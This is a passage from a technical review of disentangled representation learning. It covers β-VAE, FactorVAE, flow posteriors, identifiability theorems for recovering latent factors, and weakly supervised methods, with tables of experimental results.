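Allen repeated the comparison on dSprites over a range of β, with five runs per setting. With diagonal posteriors, MIG and the diagonality of the terms in the identity both broadly increased with β, but with full posteriors neither showed a clear trend. The Jacobian term became more clearly diagonal than the curvature term, so the evidence is stronger for C1 than for C2. Allen also lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training and obtained both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions. DynamicVAE had already achieved both by lowering β.

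Simon and colleagues went beyond a full covariance by replacing β-VAE's Gaussian posterior with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into a much more flexible distribution. They kept the encoder and decoder design, the training procedure and the prior the same. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Data set and metric | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE with flow posterior |
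|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, FactorVAE score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.07 | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| 3D Shapes, FactorVAE score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.87 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |
| 3D Shapes, MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.24 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

The flow posterior lowered every score. On dSprites, the drop of 0.05 in the FactorVAE score is about one standard error, so chance could explain it. The other three drops from β-VAE are between 2.7 and 3 standard errors. MIG fell by more than half on both data sets. We would expect this difference between the metrics if the codes were rotated, since a moderate rotation lowers MIG but can leave the FactorVAE score unchanged.

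A more flexible posterior, such as a flow, should also make it easier to match the prior and so to make the dimensions independent. If independence were enough, disentanglement should have improved, but it declined. Part of the decline could be because a flow may be harder to train than a Gaussian.

### Flows have a total correlation penalty too

Simon and colleagues support their conclusion with a second argument, about normalising flows trained on their own as image models. Such a flow maps each image $x$ to a code $z$ of the same size and maximises the exact log-probability of the data under a standard normal prior. Because the map is invertible, its average loss is

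$$-\mathbb{E}_x[\log p(x)]=H+\mathrm{TC}+\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. The loss penalises total correlation with a weight of 1, just as an ordinary VAE does. Yet standard flows do not generally produce disentangled codes.

Independence does not explain disentanglement even in FactorVAE, which gives total correlation a much larger weight. A flow that fits the data perfectly already has zero total correlation, so multiplying the penalty by 36 would change nothing there. The flow has no noisy encoder with a diagonal covariance, and nothing else in its objective favours perpendicular columns.

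### How the data and the pixel loss help

A diagonal posterior favours directions that are perpendicular in pixel space. These directions often match the factors in dSprites, but whether they do depends on the images. Moving a square to the right turns pixels white along its right edge and black along its left edge, whereas enlarging it turns pixels white along both. The dot product of these two changes is zero, so position and scale are perpendicular. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences* therefore distinguishes alignment with the decoder's local axes from disentanglement of meaningful factors.

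Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much VAEs depend on this coincidence by altering the images while keeping the factors:

1. They trained several β-VAEs and selected the most and the least disentangled.
2. They trained a network to add a small pattern to each image, so that the code of the entangled model became better for reconstructing it and the code of the disentangled model became worse.
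3. They trained new models on the altered images.

No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The control used random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
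| FactorVAE | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| PCL | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE, learns from the order of images in a sequence. Its scores did not fall, so the factors could still be recovered from the altered images with that extra information. On 3D Shapes, all three VAEs lost most of their disentanglement, whereas noise did no harm. Retuning the regularisation strength restored some of the lost disentanglement, but only at settings where dimensions began to collapse.

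The dSprites result is less clear for FactorVAE. Its MIG fell less on the altered images than under plain noise, so there is no sign that the targeted pattern did specific damage. Zietlow and colleagues designed the pattern around the codes of β-VAEs, and the penalty on total correlation may have partly protected FactorVAE, although it gave no protection on 3D Shapes.

The reconstruction loss also matters, because it determines which images count as similar. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) reports the average squared pixel difference between dSprites images that differ in only one factor: about 0.058 for each position coordinate, 0.025 for scale, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for orientation. In standard data sets, these differences also tend to grow with the distance between factor values, so a VAE that places similar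 images close together often puts the values in the right order.

Michlo and colleagues built *XYSquares* to remove this help. In it, a red, a green and a blue square each move over a grid of 8 by 8 positions. Each square is as wide as the grid spacing, so its positions never overlap, and moving it by one step or by seven gives the same pixel error. The factors are obvious to a person, but β-VAE disentangled them very poorly. So did Ada-GVAE, which receives extra information from pairs of images that share some factors.

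Disentanglement improved when the researchers reduced the spacing so that squares at neighbouring positions overlapped. It also improved on the original images when they added a second reconstruction term that compared blurred copies. Blurring spreads each square over a wide area, so squares at nearby positions overlap. The researchers did not test FactorVAE, but its ordinary pixel loss would give it no more information about which positions are close.

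Michlo and colleagues conclude that the usual focus on regularisation is misplaced and that disentanglement is largely accidental. Their experiments support the importance of the pixel loss, but similar distances between images cannot explain the choice of axes, because rotating the latent space leaves all distances between codes unchanged. The diagonal posterior determines the axes. The two explanations complement each other, since the pixel loss defines which changes count as perpendicular.

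### What the penalty on total correlation adds

When the codes follow a standard normal distribution, rotating them leaves their total correlation at zero, so any alignment between the latent axes and the factors of variation must come from the diagonal posterior, the network or the training process. The total correlation penalty can help align the axes only when the codes are not Gaussian.

Suppose a code for dSprites represents each of the two position coordinates in one dimension, scaled to variance 1. Moving a square horizontally or vertically changes the image by the same amount, so the posterior variances are equal and the diagonal posterior does not favour these axes over their sum and difference. The rest of the ordinary VAE objective does not favour them either. Replacing the coordinates with their sum and difference raises total correlation, but the sum and difference are closer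 to Gaussian, which lowers the dimension-wise KL by exactly as much. β-VAE multiplies both terms by the same β, so the changes still cancel. FactorVAE adds weight only to total correlation, so it favours the separate coordinates.

β-VAEs often separate the coordinates anyway. One possible reason is that the encoder stretches the positions to match the normal prior. The decoder then responds less strongly to a dimension near the edge of the image than near the centre. The two dimensions therefore no longer have equal effects everywhere, and the diagonal posterior can again favour the true axes.

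The results of Simon and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the effects of the diagonal posterior and FactorVAE's penalty. On 3D Shapes, MIG was 0.17 higher with the diagonal posterior than with the flow, and another 0.07 higher for FactorVAE than for β-VAE. The second difference is about one standard error, and the FactorVAE score did not improve. On dSprites, the diagonal posterior and the penalty each raised MIG by about 0.06. The FactorVAE score was 0.08 higher for FactorVAE than for β-VAE, close to the 0.09 difference that Kim and Mnih found. The underlying VAE seems to account for most of the disentanglement on 3D Shapes, while on dSprites the penalty may contribute about as much as the diagonal posterior.

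This division is uncertain because removing FactorVAE's penalty, by setting γ to zero, gives an ordinary VAE rather than a β-VAE, and comparisons with the ordinary VAE disagree. On dSprites, Shao and colleagues found that FactorVAE did much better, whereas Roy and colleagues found almost no difference. A more direct test would be to train FactorVAE with a full-covariance or flow posterior, which would show how well the penalty can align the axes without a diagonal posterior.

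## Assumptions and supervision that make the factors recoverable

Infinitely many codes that mix the true factors can have independent dimensions and fit the data as well as the true code. Researchers exclude them either by restricting how the factors may change an observation or by giving the learner extra information, such as pairs of images that share some factors. The theorems below assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they describe what a method could recover at best.

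### Restricting how factors change the observation

Let $f$ be the function that turns the factors into an observation. The strictest assumption is that $f$ is a local isometry. Different factors then change the observation in perpendicular directions, and a small step of a given size moves it the same distance, whichever factor changes and wherever the step starts. Horan, Richardson and Weiss proved in 2021 that the factors can be recovered if $f$ is a local isometry and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

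If two local isometries $f$ and $g$ produce the same observations, the map $h=f^{-1}\circ g$ converts one set of factors into the other and preserves all small distances. By a classical theorem, such a map is a single rotation or reflection plus a shift. This reduces the non-linear problem to linear ICA, which determines the rotation when the factors are non-Gaussian.

Conformal maps preserve angles but can change distances. The columns of the Jacobian of $f$ are still perpendicular and equal in length at each point, but that length may change from point to point. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that conformal maps are identifiable with three or more independent factors if at most one is Gaussian and the densities meet a mild smoothness condition. The factors can then be recovered up to their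 order and signs, a shift and one common scale. They proved the same for two factors when both have bounded ranges. A corollary for three or more factors allows $f$ to transform each factor separately before applying a conformal map, so one factor can have a stronger effect than another.

These assumptions can fail even for images of a white square with slightly blurred edges. Moving, enlarging or rotating the square changes only the pixels along its edges. If its side is $a$, the squared length of the change in the image per unit step is roughly proportional to $2a$ for each position coordinate, $a$ for the side length and $a^3/3$ for orientation. Local isometry fails when size varies, because moving a larger square changes more pixels. Position and size alone satisfy the conformal assumption after rescaling, because the ratio between their effects is fixed. Adding orientation violates it,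 because the effect of rotation grows faster with size. The changes produced by all four factors remain perpendicular to one another.

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, keep only this last property. Their motivating example is a room in which several people talk at once and microphones record mixtures of the voices. Each speaker's position determines how that voice reaches the microphones, and nobody has arranged the positions to suit one another. Gresele and colleagues express this lack of coordination as perpendicular columns, and measure violations by

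$$C_{\mathrm{IMA}}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_i\log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}\right\|-\log|\det J_f|\right].$$

For two factors whose effects meet at an angle φ, the bracketed term is $-\log\sin\varphi$, which is zero at 90 degrees and 0.35 at 45 degrees. Reizinger and colleagues later linked the same quantity to the ELBO of a VAE.

Gresele and colleagues proved that $C_{\mathrm{IMA}}$ is positive for two known families of wrong solutions. The first is the conditional-percentile codes that date back to Darmois, for which the proof assumes that the observed variables are dependent. The second uses the rotation from the 2019 impossibility theorem. For this family, the proof assumes that $f$ is conformal and at least one factor is non-Gaussian, and it covers nearly all rotations. In experiments with five and seven factors, they trained 50 models at each of three penalty weights. Most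 models fitted the data well at every weight, but those trained with the penalty recovered the factors better.

Some wrong solutions remain even after two families are ruled out. If the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point are independent standard normal variables, then its distance from the centre and its angle are also independent. The coordinate directions are perpendicular in both systems, so $C_{\mathrm{IMA}}$ is zero for both. Buchholz and colleagues extended this counterexample to every smooth distribution that is unchanged by any rotation.

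They consider such cases exceptional, and proved a weaker result for perpendicular columns in general. If $f$ stays fixed near the boundary, one cannot continuously deform the true solution without changing the data. An unrestricted $f$ does allow this. For example, one can rotate the factor values around a point by an angle that depends on their distance from it and falls to zero before the boundary, which keeps uniform factors uniform. With perpendicular columns, a wrong solution could still exist, but one could not reach it by gradually deforming the true one in the interior.

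### The orthogonality propositions of 2026

Simon and colleagues went further and proved that perpendicular columns can determine the factors without $f$ being conformal. They gave two versions:

- **Proposition 1.** The factors are independent, and at most one is Gaussian.
- **Proposition 2.** The factors may be dependent, but they have bounded ranges and every combination of their values can occur.

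In both versions, the factors are recoverable up to their order and a separate re-expression of each one. The second version requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, even if some are rare. For example, two binary factors that match 90% of the time still occur in all four combinations, but if they always match, nobody can tell them apart.

Simon and colleagues illustrate Proposition 2 with the ball on a field. Without independence, perpendicularity does not determine whether the factors are Cartesian coordinates or distance and angle from the centre. On a field of 100 by 60 metres, every pair of Cartesian coordinates within the field's limits occurs. But the ball can be at most 50 metres from the centre along the field's length and 30 metres across its width, so some combinations of distance and angle never occur. Proposition 2 therefore favours the Cartesian coordinates,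 even if players mostly keep the ball near one diagonal.

Both propositions also require $f$ to be invertible and real-analytic, which means that a Taylor series describes it around every point. They depend heavily on two further conditions. The first is that, once each factor is converted to its percentile, $f$ must extend smoothly to the ends of each factor's range, up to an allowed rotation, without collapsing or going to infinity. Distance and angle violate this condition because every angle gives the same point at distance zero. The condition therefore excludes the polar counterexample, which requiring non-Gaussian factors would not, since neither distance nor angle is Gaussian. It also excludes a linear $f$ with unbounded factors, so Proposition 1 does not cover all of linear ICA.

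The other condition concerns two models, $f$ and $g$, that produce the same observations. At each point, each model's factors act along perpendicular directions, and a matrix $R$ rotates one model's directions into the other's. The condition requires that if all derivatives of $R$ with respect to single factors vanish at a point, all its mixed derivatives vanish there too.

A short proof is possible when $f$ and $g$ are conformal and both sets of factors are uniform between 0 and 1:

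1. The map $h=f^{-1}\circ g$ is conformal, so its Jacobian is a rotation or reflection times a scalar $\lambda$.
2. It sends a uniform distribution to a uniform distribution, so it preserves volume and $|\lambda|^d=1$.
3. It therefore preserves distances as well as angles, which makes it one rotation or reflection plus a shift.
4. The only such maps that send the cube of possible values onto itself reorder the factors or reverse some of them.

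Simon and colleagues sketch a similar argument for other distributions by first re-expressing the factors. This usually destroys the conformal property, so the short argument is complete only in the uniform case.

The general proof starts at the boundary. In percentile coordinates, $h$ maps the cube onto itself, taking faces to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, the two models' directions must be the same except for order and sign, so $R$ is constant there. Each corner has an edge in every factor direction, so every derivative of $R$ with respect to a single factor is zero at the corner. By the condition on $R$, the mixed derivatives are also zero there. Because $R$ is real-analytic, it must then be constant everywhere.

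The condition on $R$ is hard to replace. For two factors with percentiles $u_1$ and $u_2$, the boundary argument does not exclude a rotation by the angle $u_1(1-u_1)u_2(1-u_2)$, which is zero on every edge of the unit square but not inside it. Simon and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together belongs to none of them. This is a reasonable way to define a factor, but the condition does not follow from the columns being perpendicular.

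They tested the propositions on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors and an equal number of observed variables. The factors were either independent or dependent, and the true $f$ was either conformal or a more general map whose Jacobian has perpendicular columns. For each case they trained normalising flows with and without the $C_{\mathrm{IMA}}$ penalty, running each configuration 30 times for a total of 720 models. All the models fitted the data about equally well. The unpenalised flows consistently failed to recover the factors, whereas the penalised ones often recovered them almost perfectly. Results were similar for dependent and independent factors.

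Recovery declined at nine factors, where training sometimes produced codes that folded the space of factor values onto itself. To counter this, the researchers added a loss that keeps boundary points in place, which requires some knowledge of the true domain. They measured recovery partly by the mean correlation coefficient, which Joshi and colleagues found can be misleadingly high for correlated factors. But a second measure, which compares the Jacobians directly and is zero only for exact recovery, showed the same pattern.

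### Gaussian factors

Simon and colleagues exclude two Gaussian factors in their first proposition, while Allen proves identifiability for the standard Gaussian prior that VAEs use. Allen's theorem requires the true generator and the learned decoder to satisfy both C1 (perpendicular columns) and C2 (the strength of a factor's effect does not depend on the other factors). The two must also produce the same distribution of noise-free observations, and its log-density must curve differently along different factor directions at almost every point. The factors are then identifiable up to order and sign.

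The linear example with variances 4 and 1 shows how Gaussian factors can be identifiable. The true generator stretches one factor by 2 and the other by 1, so the observations form an elliptical cloud. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the cloud unchanged, but the generator's columns are no longer perpendicular (their dot product has magnitude 1.5), so C1 excludes the rotated code. If the variances were equal, the columns would stay perpendicular after any rotation, but the curvature condition excludes this case.

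The results are compatible. Simon and colleagues allow all factors to have equally strong effects, so they need the factors to be non-Gaussian to tell them apart. Allen allows Gaussian factors but assumes that no two have equally strong effects.

Allen's assumptions are also stricter than those of Simon and colleagues in one respect. Under C1 and C2, one can re-express each factor so that a unit step always changes the observation by the same distance, which makes the generator a local isometry. The blurred square and the shapes in dSprites fail C2, but the blurred square satisfies the perpendicularity that Simon and colleagues assume. Allen's theorem also does not apply if two position coordinates are uniformly distributed and have constant effects, because both curvatures are then zero.

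The two papers also define the true factors differently. When a linear Gaussian generator has columns that are not perpendicular, its original latent variables cannot be recovered. A user who wants those variables would consider this a failure, but Allen does not, because the data depend only on the principal axes and their variances.

### What remains of the impossibility theorem

Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result narrows that view but is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which Locatello and colleagues stated for arbitrary generative models. The Locatello construction still produces mixed codes when the generator has perpendicular columns. Simon and colleagues' assumptions rule out those codes because their decoders would violate the assumptions.

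If the true factors do not act in perpendicular directions, the same restrictions can rule out the true code and leave a wrong one that still fits the data well. With two factors, for example, the observations form a surface, and every smooth surface has perpendicular coordinates around each point, whether or not the true factors follow them.

Even dSprites violates the assumptions. For a thin ellipse tilted at 45 degrees, moving right and moving down turn many of the same pixels white, so the changes these two movements make to the image are not perpendicular. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its image does not determine its orientation. The propositions also do not cover discrete factors such as shape. The colours in 3D Shapes fit the assumptions better, because wall hue and floor hue change different pixels.

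Factors are likely to be harder to recover from photographs. A brighter lamp and a paler object lighten many of the same pixels, so their effects are closer to parallel than perpendicular. Natural data may also lack combinations that are physically possible. Simon and colleagues give the example of a heated room on a mountain, which breaks the usual relation between altitude and temperature but may never appear in the data.

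Simon and colleagues reply that perpendicular influence defines a meaningful factor, so researchers need not verify it in each data set. They also cite image generators that Wei and colleagues trained with an orthogonality penalty in 2021 as evidence that the condition works on realistic images. This definition makes the theorem easier to apply but less useful in practice, since the recovered factors may not be the ones a person would name. Enforcing the condition exactly also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

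### Sparse decoders and quantised codes

Other assumptions restrict which observed variables each factor affects. Zheng, Ng and Zhang proved in 2022 that independent factors can be identifiable if the pattern of influences is sparse enough. Roughly, for every factor there must be a group of observed variables that have only that factor in common. This is plausible for a table whose columns measure different things. The assumption is a poor fit for dSprites, because position, scale and orientation all affect the same region of the image.

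Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2024) recovered quantised factors from sudden jumps in the density of factor values. A smooth invertible $f$ can bend the lines along which the density jumps but cannot remove them. If the jumps form a grid aligned with the factors, we can tell from the data which grid cell an observation belongs to. This gives a coarse value for each factor, such as "left" or "right", even when the factors are dependent. Discrete codes such as FactorQVAE's have a related bias, because a rotated grid of codes no longer fits a codebook that assigns values to each dimension separately. However, this bias alone does not guarantee that the grid follows the true factors.

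### Observations from different contexts

Extra information can replace assumptions about $f$. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues introduced the identifiable VAE, which uses a second observed variable $u$, such as a time stamp or class label. The prior on the factors depends on $u$, and the factors need to be independent only within each context (each value of $u$). *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) analyses this model and several related ones by examining how the factors' log-density changes from one context to another.

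Suppose that in context $u$ every factor is Gaussian, with its own mean and variance. Relative to a reference context $u_0$,

$$\log\frac{p(z|u)}{p(z|u_0)}=\sum_{j=1}^d\big[a_j(u)\,z_j+b_j(u)\,z_j^2\big]+c(u).$$

Suppose another model, with factors $z'$, produces the same observations in every context. The same map converts $z$ to $z'$ in every context, so the Jacobian determinant relating their densities cancels in the ratio. The two models' ratios must therefore be equal, which gives one equation for each context other than $u_0$.

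With $2d+1$ contexts whose coefficients differ in linearly independent ways, we can solve these equations for all the $z_j$ and $z_j^2$. Each is then a weighted sum of the $z'_i$ and $(z'_i)^2$, plus a constant. The expression for $z_j^2$ must also equal the square of the expression for $z_j$. If $z_j$ contained both $z'_1$ and $z'_2$, its square would contain their product, and if it contained $(z'_1)^2$, its square would contain a fourth power, neither of which appears in the weighted sum. So $z_j$ is a linear function of a single $z'_i$, and the factors are recoverable up to order, sign, scale and shift.

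For two factors, this takes five contexts. The variances must change as well as the means. If two Gaussian factors had equal variances in every context, rotating them would change only their means, so the rotated factors would still be independent and would fit the data equally well. In the general condition of Khemakhem and colleagues, each factor's distribution has $k$ adjustable parameters, and recovering $d$ factors requires data from $dk+1$ suitable contexts.

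Contexts do not remove every problem with correlated factors. Height and foot length are correlated partly because adults are larger than children, and recording age would account for that part. If height and foot length are still correlated among people of the same age, the model's independence assumption fails.

### Pairs that share some factors

Two frames of a video may show the same object in different positions. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) models such pairs by drawing factor values for the first observation, then keeping a randomly chosen subset and redrawing the rest for the second. The learner sees both observations but no factor values. The paper proves that knowing how many factors changed, without knowing which ones, can be enough to recover the factors up to their order and a separate invertible transformation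 of each one.

If every pair shared the same subset of factors, the pairs would separate the shared factors from the others but not the factors within either group. Varying the subset solves this. For example, if some pairs share scale and orientation and others share scale and colour, we can isolate scale because it is the only factor common to both kinds of pair. But if horizontal and vertical position always changed together, we could not use the pairs to distinguish them from their sum and difference.

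Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not even need the number of changed factors. It adds the following steps to a β-VAE:

1. Encode both images and compute the KL divergence between their two posteriors in each dimension.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest of these divergences.
3. Treat the dimensions below the threshold as shared, and replace their two posteriors with one that has the average mean and variance.
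4. Decode both codes and train on the sum of the two β-VAE objectives.

For example, divergences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 3.1 and 4.0 give a threshold of 2.01, so the method averages the first three dimensions. In a code that mixes the factors, a change in one factor would affect several dimensions, and averaging any of them would discard information needed for reconstruction. The model can avoid this loss by concentrating each change in few dimensions.

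The threshold can misclassify a small change. If two factors changed, with divergences of 4.0 and 0.8, the method would average the second as if it were shared. Ada-GVAE still depends on the pixel loss, which explains its failure on XYSquares. The main difficulty is collecting suitable pairs. Video supplies them easily, but only for the factors that change from frame to frame.

### A few labelled observations

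Labels can help during training or after it. After training, they can be used to identify well-disentangled models, which Locatello and colleagues could not do without labels. Researchers train many models on unlabelled data, score them on a small labelled set and keep the best. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, a 2019 study of more than 52,000 models, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a data set were enough for this, even when the labels were imprecise or incomplete. On dSprites, that is about 74 to 3,700 images.

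Selecting a run works only if at least one has already separated the factors, and it multiplies the computation by the number of runs. The alternative is to add a loss during training that ties particular dimensions to the labelled factors. Separating those factors then depends less on chance, and the model uses the coordinates that the labels specify, but the loss gives no such guidance for unlabelled factors. Labels can also help adjust a trained model. Träuble and colleagues used 100 of them to reduce the mixing of two correlated factors.

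None of these methods has a proof that so few labels determine the factors everywhere. They work because the VAE has already learned a smooth code that needs only a limited correction. A fair comparison must also include an ordinary supervised model trained on the same labels.

### Actions and grouped observations

A physicist can often choose which experiment to run on a system without knowing the system's properties. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) use the fact that the outcomes of different experiments depend on different properties. For example, the force on an object depends on its mass $m$ in a gravitational field and on its charge $q$ in an electric field. The model must predict each outcome from as few latent dimensions as possible.

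If the experimenter can measure each force alone and both together, requiring a minimal code separates mass from charge, because predicting the electric force takes two dimensions of the code $(m,\,m+q)$ but only one of $(m,\,q)$. If the data include only the gravitational and combined measurements, the two codes are equally good, and only the mass is determined.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues proved the general version of this argument. Any two minimal codes agree, up to an invertible transformation, on the dimensions that a set of experiments has in common. Factors that always occur in the same experiments can still mix. The theorem assumes that each outcome is an exact function of the factors.

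The VAIR model has one encoder that computes the means of the code from the observation and another that computes the variances from the action. The KL term encourages VAIR to fill unneeded dimensions with noise, so the variances show which factors matter for each experiment. The link between this training and a truly minimal code is heuristic. Unlike an identifiable VAE, VAIR uses the same prior for every action.

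Grouped data provide a weaker signal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, studied simulated trajectories that were grouped by physical system, without giving the learner the systems' parameters. An encoder reads one trajectory, and a second network uses the resulting code to predict another trajectory from the same system with a different starting state. The code helps with this prediction only if it describes what the two trajectories have in common.

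They also chose the smallest code that captured the differences between systems. It had one dimension for a fluid equation with varying viscosity, one for flow around a cylinder with varying viscosity, and two for a chemical reaction model with two varying parameters, which matches the true number of factors in each case. In the two fluid cases, the code also rose or fell steadily with viscosity.

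The fluid results do not test disentanglement, because there is only one factor and so nothing to mix. With two factors, a code could have the right number of dimensions and correspond smoothly to the true parameters, but its dimensions could still mix those parameters. The members of each group share all their physical parameters, so grouping separates these parameters from the starting state but not from one another.

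### What each approach recovers

The table assumes that each method's other conditions hold. "Re-expression" means a separate invertible change of scale for each factor, which may be non-linear.

| Assumption or signal | What is recoverable | Cost or difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry; independent factors, at most one Gaussian | All factors, up to order, sign and shift | Every factor's effect must have the same size everywhere |
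| Conformal map; independent factors, at most one Gaussian | All factors, up to order, sign, shift and common scale | At each point, all factors must have equally strong effects |
| Perpendicular columns and independence alone | Not all factors in general; some known wrong solutions are excluded | Needs the full Jacobian, and polar counterexamples remain |
| Perpendicular columns, both regularity conditions, and either independence with at most one Gaussian or all combinations | All factors, up to order and re-expression | The condition on pairs of models is hard to verify; exact training is too expensive for images |
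| C1, C2 and differing curvatures, with a Gaussian prior | All factors, up to order and sign | Excludes factors that alter the strength of one another's effects |
| Context variable, with Gaussian factors in each context | All factors, up to order, sign, scale and shift | At least $2d+1$ sufficiently different contexts, recorded for every observation |
| Pairs that share some factors | Factors that the varying shared subsets isolate, up to order and re-expression | Pairs in which different subsets of factors change |
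| A few labels | Labelled factors in the chosen coordinates, without a general guarantee | Human labelling, and many trained models if labels serve only for selection |
| Known actions | Groups of factors that different experiments separate, up to re-expression of each group | Control over the experiments, and outcomes that depend on different factors |
| Trajectories grouped by system | In the reported experiments, the number of factors and a code for them, possibly mixed | A record of which trajectories belong together |
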